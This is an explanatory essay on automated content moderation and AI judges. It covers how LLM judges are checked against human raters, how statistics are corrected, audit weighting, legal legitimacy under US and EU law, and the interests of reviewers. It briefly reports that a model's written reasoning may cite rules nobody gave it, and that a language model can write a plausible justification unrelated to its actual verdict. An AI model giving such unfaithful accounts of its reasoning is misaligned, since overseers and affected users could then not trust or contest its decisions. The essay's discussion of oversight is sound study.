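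OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that labels items according to rules in its prompt. When the prompt contained several sets of rules at once, the larger version labeled 46.3% of items correctly under every set, compared with 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model and 43.2% for GPT-5. This is a strict test. With five sets of rules and independent errors, for example, a model that was about 86% accurate on each set would also score about 46%.

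A platform may have to shorten its rules for such a model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Adding more sets of rules makes the model slightly less accurate. The guide also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to people. Developers who don't want to write their own rules can use the ready-made set provided by OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), but they then adopt OpenAI's judgments about what teenagers should see.

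A model that reads written rules still needs human labels. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts, and it tests these models on a golden set of labeled examples. A supervisor also can't fully trust the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI warns may contain rules that nobody gave the model.

These models also take a lot of computing to run. Majumdar and colleagues had to run one rule-reading model ten times for each post, once per label. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing on this kind of safety reasoning. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content goes to its rule-reading model. If those classifiers learned from old labels, a new kind of violation may never reach the model that has the new rules.

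### Weekly checks and blind review

People's standards can shift without anyone rewriting a rule, and a platform will notice only if it keeps comparing its model with people. Netflix does this for a judge model that checks short explanations of why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe the routine. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The majority verdict serves as the standard, and software scores both the judge and each rater against it. It raises an alert if

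judge's score < mean of the raters' scores − 2 × their standard deviation.

If three raters score 86%, 90% and 94%, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reach 82%. The limit drops when hard explanations make the raters disagree more, but it also drops when one rater is careless. With scores of 78%, 90% and 96%, the judge would need only about 70%.

A sample of 300 is better for detecting a sudden failure than a slow decline. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a drop of one or two points could easily go unnoticed in any one week.

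No alert occurred during a five-week test with tens of millions of customers, so Netflix hasn't yet seen its automatic retuning work in live use. Raters still found problems in the weekly reading. For example, the system compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every requirement but were confusing. Measuring how well the judge agrees with the raters can miss such problems because both follow the same guidelines. When a problem recurred, Netflix's experts rewrote the guidelines for both.

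Such comparisons are unreliable if the model's verdicts sway the raters. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta tries to prevent this when it evaluates AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. A judge model and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, that label is final; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators then audit a sample of these decisions.

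Luo and Gao measure a judge's quality as the share of real problems it flags minus the share of acceptable conversations it flags. A judge that flags 30% of each scores zero and is no better than chance. At the first audit, Meta's judge scored −0.02 at detecting failures caused by the AI agent itself. By then, it had been in use for over a year, and the measures of its separate parts had all looked acceptable. Its score rose to 0.55 by the last reported audit, when people working with the judge scored 0.61.

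This score also shows how much the judge's figures will understate a real change. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the change it reports is the true change multiplied by the score. With a score of 0.55, the judge would report a real fall of 10 points in the failure rate as a fall of 5.5 points.

For one agent, the combined process correctly classified 82.1% of tasks as completed or uncompleted, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone. The gain was similar for a second agent, though Luo and Gao report no margins of error. The process is weakest when the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, because their agreement ends the review unless an audit happens to include that conversation.

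### Correcting a model's statistics

People can correct a model's estimate of how common violations are without correcting its individual verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how to do this and how to calculate the remaining uncertainty. Let f be the model's verdict on a post and y the human verdict, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The model judges N posts, and people check a separate random sample of n posts that the model has also judged. The corrected rate is

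(average of f over the N posts) − (average of f − y over the n checked posts).

Suppose the model reports violations in 8% of a million posts. People check 1,000 others and find that it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 5. It overstated the number of violations by 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 points, so the corrected rate is 6.5%. The standard error is

√(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² is the variance. Here the variance of f − y is 0.025 − 0.015², or about 0.0248. With a million posts, the second term hardly matters, and the standard error is about 0.5 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5.5% and 7.5%.

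The human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 0.78 points, and people would have to check about 2,400 posts to reduce it to 0.5. This model agrees with people on 97.5% of posts, more often than a model that approved everything would (93.5%), so the factor-of-two limit on how much judge models can reduce human checking doesn't apply.

A very inaccurate model can make the estimate worse than one based on human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's verdicts by a weight, λ, which software chooses from the data. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human verdicts. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error to 0.45 points. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the model is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

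The human labeling required is modest, but it has to be planned. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, and warns that planners who count a model's verdicts as human labels will collect too few labels from people.

The method assumes that the checked posts come from the same mix as the rest, and that the model wasn't trained on them. A golden set full of unusual items breaks the first assumption, as does last year's sample if users now post different things. The method also corrects only the overall rate of violations, so a platform could report the right rate while wrongly removing thousands of posts and missing just as many violations.

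### Random audits with weights

A platform that reviews suspicious posts more often than others can correct its estimates with the same inverse-probability weights that correct its training data. If π is a post's chance of review, then

estimated number of violations = Σ y/π,

summed over all the reviewed posts.

Suppose a model gives high scores to 20,000 of a million posts. People review 1,000 of these and find 600 violations. Each counts 20 times, for a total of 12,000. They also review 1,000 of the 980,000 low-scoring posts and find 5 violations. Each counts 980 times, which adds 4,900. The estimate is 16,900 violations, or 1.7% of all posts. Without the weights, the estimate would be 30%.

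The second part of the audit corrects for selective labels. In this example, that part accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated violations.

But large weights magnify human mistakes. If reviewers wrongly mark just 0.5% of acceptable posts as violations, they will find about 5 "violations" among the 1,000 low-scoring posts even if there are none, so all 4,900 could be the result of reviewer error. A second person should check every violation that reviewers find in this group, and also some of the posts they approved.

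### Enough people who judge independently

All of these repairs need enough people who still judge cases for themselves. Netflix's weekly sample requires about 900 judgments, which would take 30 hours at two minutes each. A moderation platform that wanted the same check for 20 languages and ten kinds of violation would need 200 such samples a week, which would take about 150 full-time reviewers. Large platforms can afford this, but it is easy to cut when the model seems to be working. The specialists who maintain golden sets also need experience judging cases, and a platform that no longer employs ordinary reviewers can't promote its best ones into that role.

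A loss of independence is harder to notice. In the example with the million posts, suppose the checkers could see the model's verdicts and accepted half of its mistakes. They would find an overstatement of about 0.75 points instead of 1.5, and the corrected rate would be 7.25% instead of 6.5%. The standard error would fall from 0.5 points to 0.35, so the less accurate estimate would look more precise.

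At Meta, Luo and Gao tracked human reviewers' scores for several months. Once the reviewers' labels came to agree with the audit on every measure, Luo and Gao treated the reviewers' accuracy as impossible to measure rather than perfect. They don't explain the agreement, but the auditors may have begun to accept the labels they were supposed to check.

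## By what right an automated reviewer decides

Higher accuracy wouldn't settle every objection to an automated reviewer. Even if it is as accurate as the best human reviewers and follows the current rules, a user whose post it removes may object that nobody with authority chose the standard it applied, that nobody heard their side, or that nobody will answer for the decision. The reviewers whose decisions trained it may object that they never agreed to train their replacement.

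Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that platforms should aim for legitimacy, meaning a justified claim to use their power, and that accuracy is only part of this. In easy cases, such as obvious spam, users mostly want a quick, correct decision from a process they can see. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree about the answer. Even US Supreme Court justices disagreed in 26 of the 43 free speech cases they decided over 20 years. Good reasons and a chance to take part therefore matter more in these cases.

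A case can be hard because the facts are unclear. "Cheesehead" is a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, but a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur. A case can also be hard because rules conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance.

Huang thinks language models would be more useful for separating hard cases from easy ones than for making slightly more accurate decisions. But some hard cases look easy. Facebook once removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed Facebook's rules but overturned it because it conflicted with the company's stated values and with human rights law. Reviewers who knew the rules would probably have agreed about this comment, as they did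 about the Myanmar post, so software that looked for disagreement would have classified it as easy.

### Who authorized the rule

An officer who refuses a visa has the authority to decide that application, but usually not to decide how colleagues must treat similar applicants five years later. Training a model on many such decisions can turn them into something like a general rule. Suppose officers refused 60% of applicants with short employment histories, each time because of something else in the file that the model can't see. A model that picks the more common verdict will refuse every applicant with a short employment history, even though no officer decided that this justifies a refusal.

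Under US administrative law, an agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish it and let the public comment, while an agency that decides one person's case has to give that person notice and a chance to respond. In 2008, the law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without either set of safeguards. She was writing about hand-coded programs, such as those that decided who got public benefits in Colorado and Texas. Programmers routinely changed the rules while translating them into code, often by accident, although they had no authority to make rules. A trained model can apply a mistaken rule that nobody wrote down.

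The usual reply is that institutions may delegate decisions. A minister doesn't read every visa file, and the managers who adopt a model may be entitled to set their department's rules. On this view, the model's authority comes from those managers, and the past human decisions are only evidence about how to decide well.

It seems right that the archive doesn't bind anyone until somebody with authority chooses to use it, provided that the managers know what they are adopting. Citron objects that agency heads can't legitimize changes they cannot see. Lawyers and officers at Canada's immigration department read its if-then rules before use, so they can approve them knowingly. A manager who learns only that a neural network is 95% accurate approves its results without knowing what standard produced them. Using a model that reads the current written rules is easier to justify, because somebody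 with authority wrote them, though the model's interpretation of a vague word still comes from its training.

Citron and Ryan Calo later proposed a stricter standard in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that agencies should adopt a tool only when it strengthens the basis of the agencies' legitimacy. A tool that only saved money would fail this test unless the agency spent the savings on something like better hearings.

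Platforms have a weaker claim because, as Huang notes, no constitution or election gives them their power. They can point out that users accepted the terms of service. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues against relying on this kind of consent to automated judgment, because nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some calculation suggests they would be better off. The argument is strongest for people who depend on the state, because a welfare applicant can't apply to a different government. Someone who loses a social media account can often use another platform, but a small business with all its customers on Instagram may also have little choice.

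Automated review can also continue after the reason for adopting it has passed. When platforms turned to automated moderation early in the Covid pandemic, EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the new processes should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. Six years later, EFF described automation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

### Reasons and a hearing

People who lose their benefits need to know why before they can show the decision was wrong. Citron found that automated notices often gave little explanation, and that the Colorado and Texas systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearings didn't necessarily help, because hearing officers tend to assume a computer is right. A legal rule against biased officers wouldn't cover this assumption, since courts mostly look for a personal connection to someone in the case.

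A proper challenge to an automated decision might require an expert to examine the software. US courts decide whether to require such extra steps by weighing the person's interest, the likely improvement in accuracy and the cost to the government. Citron argues that this test goes wrong when courts apply it to software one case at a time.

A court that looks at one case counts the whole cost of an examination but only a tiny part of the gain. For example, say a person stands to lose $3,000 in benefits, and a $60,000 examination has a 50% chance of finding a fault and saving those benefits. The expected gain is $1,500, so a court would refuse to order the examination. But if the same fault would affect 200 people a year, the expected gain is $300,000 in the first year.

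The calculation depends on somebody fixing the fault for everyone. Facebook users won 210 appeals over the Colombian police cartoon while the mistaken entry that caused the removals stayed in the system. Fixing a trained model is also harder than correcting a line of code, because retraining it on one kind of case can change its decisions on others. Still, Citron's argument is a good reason to hold more thorough hearings about automated decisions than about individual human ones.

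*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four possible grounds for a right to have a person make the original decision: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and being given reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider harm to society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right, and that the dispute is really about when people get involved, since people design and train the software anyway.

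Huq gives one example in which a right to a human decision would have helped and another in which human decisions left people worse off. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after she failed an automated background check. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. People then made the choices instead, and they found defective pipes much less often.

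Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the defendants it gives a 10% risk of missing court do miss it. This right is useful when there are outcomes to check against. In content moderation, the check is usually another human verdict, so someone must still decide whose verdict should count. Calibration also does little for the individual. A system that is right about 99% of 100,000 applicants is wrong about 1,000 of them, and each of those needs a way to get the decision changed. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) call for both regulators who can test a scoring system and a meaningful chance for individuals to challenge their scores.

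The strongest reply to the demand for human judgment is that people often get little of it now. A Canadian lawyer estimated that each temporary residence file gets less than two minutes, which leaves little time to consider anyone's arguments. Outside contractors decide many moderation cases in seconds, and users rarely learn the contractor's reasoning. An automated reviewer that asked a user for context and then gave a specific reason could improve on this, but only if that reason was the one that affected the verdict. A model trained only on verdicts can decide to remove a post, and a language model can then write a plausible justification that had nothing to do with the decision. A user could rebut that justification without changing the verdict.

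### What people regard as fair

People are more likely to obey decisions they think are fair, so whether they accept a process matters in practice, though it is a different question from whether they should. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 US Facebook users to judge four moderation decisions each. The researchers chose real posts that people disagreed about. They told participants that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, and they assigned the outcome at random. Participants then answered five questions, on topics such as trust and fairness, which gave a total score with a range of 20 points.

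Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, though the researchers had expected juries to beat the experts. The difference between algorithms and contractors was too small to be reliable. Participants worried that random users would impose their own opinions, which is relevant to platforms considering the simulated juries of jury learning. About half of the participants picked the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but a third picked it as the least trustworthy. Many said that it couldn't understand nuance.

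Agreement with the outcome mattered far more than any of this. Going from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a decision raised its score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. A platform could therefore raise its ratings more by giving most users the outcome they liked than by improving its process. The sample was small and the descriptions of each process were short. The study also predates ChatGPT, so the ranking of algorithms may have changed.

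*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested what people think of AI judges. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost a dispute over a camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether other people could follow how the judge reached the decision. The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people. Both experiments described the judge as highly competent. The table shows how much each feature changed the average fairness rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

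| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In these experiments, the hearing before an algorithm consisted of Smith talking to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants, who only read about the hearing, thought it made the algorithm's procedure fairer, by roughly as much as a hearing did for a human judge. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having somebody listen to your argument, and that may still be true for the person in court.

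The researchers conclude that courts could offset the disadvantage of an AI judge. In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together add 0.58 points, the same amount the algorithm loses. But an AI judge with both features would then only match a human judge with neither, and a human judge with both would still score higher.

The 2022 study also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, while the feeling that Smith had a voice accounted for only 2%. If this is right, people might accept AI judges once they believe AI makes fewer mistakes. But the researchers didn't vary these beliefs, so the percentages depend on strong assumptions about cause and effect.

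In a follow-up with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement that courts and agencies are most likely to choose, in which a person sees an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. They report in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that this eliminated the fairness gap overall but only reduced it among Black liberals. The human review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief, and even the brief review was enough to eliminate the overall gap, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement for a talk on the research.

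The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their result is a good reason not to judge a process by how fair it seems to the public. If people are satisfied once a human signs off, public complaints won't reveal that the human barely reviewed the decision.

### Somebody who can answer for the decision

A model can't be fired or called before a parliamentary committee, so a person has to answer for what it does. That accountability is only meaningful if the person can change the result. In a 2016 sentencing case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge in the process.

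Citron argues that the need for human discretion depends on the kind of rule. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is easy to automate because it settles the outcome in advance. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, so somebody has to decide what was reasonable in the circumstances. She worried that agencies would replace standards with cruder rules because those are easier to program. Language models reduce this problem because they can apply vague standards. But a legislature that writes "reasonable" is also leaving somebody a choice, and it may want that person to be an official who can defend it.

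The main argument on the other side is consistency. Buckland, a former UK justice secretary, reports that supporters of AI judges expect them to be fairer because they "strictly follow precedent". This is a strong argument. An applicant shouldn't do worse because the officer slept badly, and a person who may depart from precedent can use that freedom to favor a friend.

Treating like cases alike still requires somebody to notice when two cases aren't alike. Say a department always refuses applicants who can't produce three months of bank statements, and one applicant's bank has collapsed. An official can make an exception and write down why, and colleagues can then follow the exception or reject it. If a model accepted the same application because of an odd phrase in the cover letter, it would also depart from precedent, but it would leave no reason for anyone to discuss. New readings of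 old rules need this kind of discussion, so its loss worries people who fear that prediction will stop the law from changing.

A supervisor may have the formal power to overrule the model but no time to use it. One who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If this supervisor reverses only two of them, the model may be excellent, or the supervisor may be approving decisions without checking them. An agency could find out which by mixing in 50 decisions that experts know are wrong. The supervisor is providing real oversight if they catch 45 of these, but not if they catch only three.

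### What EU law requires

EU law has no single right to a human decision. Its rules bring people in at different points, depending on the kind of decision.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post with no human involved. Users can then complain, and Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. A platform that refused an EU user's complaint fully automatically, as one account says Meta did with Camille Hanson's appeal, would break this rule. Article 20(6) doesn't say how long staff must spend on a complaint or whether someone has to read each one from the beginning, so a platform could try to comply with very brief checks.

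The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a wider range of decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

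The word "solely" seems to let an organization avoid the rule by having software produce a score and an employee make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

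The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that a triage rating like the one from the UK's old streaming tool could itself count as the decision if officers in an EU country relied on it heavily enough. An agency that wanted to avoid this would need evidence that its officers reach their own conclusions, such as a comparison of their decisions with those of officers who never saw the rating.

The AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In migration, these include systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. In the justice system, they include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include content moderation. The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of the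 tendency to rely on it too much.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay affects migration. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for the whole list in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, so the delay also covers the justice systems. Until the rules apply, people in these cases have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

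### The reviewers' own interests

Some reviewers have good reason to think they trained their replacements. In July 2025, moderators at TikTok's Berlin office went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 employees with AI and outside contractors. Protesters complained that they had trained the machines taking over their work. Two months later, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products. Internal documents Wired had seen suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

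Other job losses are harder to connect to the workers' own labels. In May 2026, Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some on its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Meta hasn't said which records it used to train its new moderation systems, so outsiders can't tell how much these employees contributed to them.

Reviewers have varied a lot in what they knew about how their decisions would be used. Facebook collected the first verdict on the Myanmar post specifically to train a classifier, so at least the company knew the purpose. But Canada's first visa model learned partly from decisions that officers had made before managers approved the plan for it, so those officers couldn't have known they were supplying training data.

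Employers can reply that they paid for the work and that the records belong to them. Employees have long written manuals and trained their successors, and few people think an employee who leaves can forbid the company to use the manual. Training an automated reviewer differs mostly in scale. A moderator who earns a day's wages for deciding 500 posts has helped build a system that may decide millions, and the employer probably set the wage with only the 500 in mind.

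There is also a case for replacing some of this work even if the workers object. APC describes moderation as underpaid labor that depends on "outsourced trauma", and software that spares people from watching videos of child abuse helps them, though less so if they lose their income at the same time. The argument hardly applies to visa officers or people who compare chatbot answers, whose work is usually much less distressing.

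When reviewers haven't consented to having a model trained on their decisions, the complaint is about what their employer owes them. The lack of consent doesn't make the model's verdict on somebody's post wrong, or deprive the platform of whatever authority it had. The employer could tell reviewers in advance that it will train a model on their decisions, pay extra for this use, or promise notice and severance if the model replaces them. A company that plans to keep collecting human labels also has a selfish reason to take such steps. Reviewers who expect careful work to lead to their replacement have little reason to be careful, and the company may not notice until it has trained a model on their labels.
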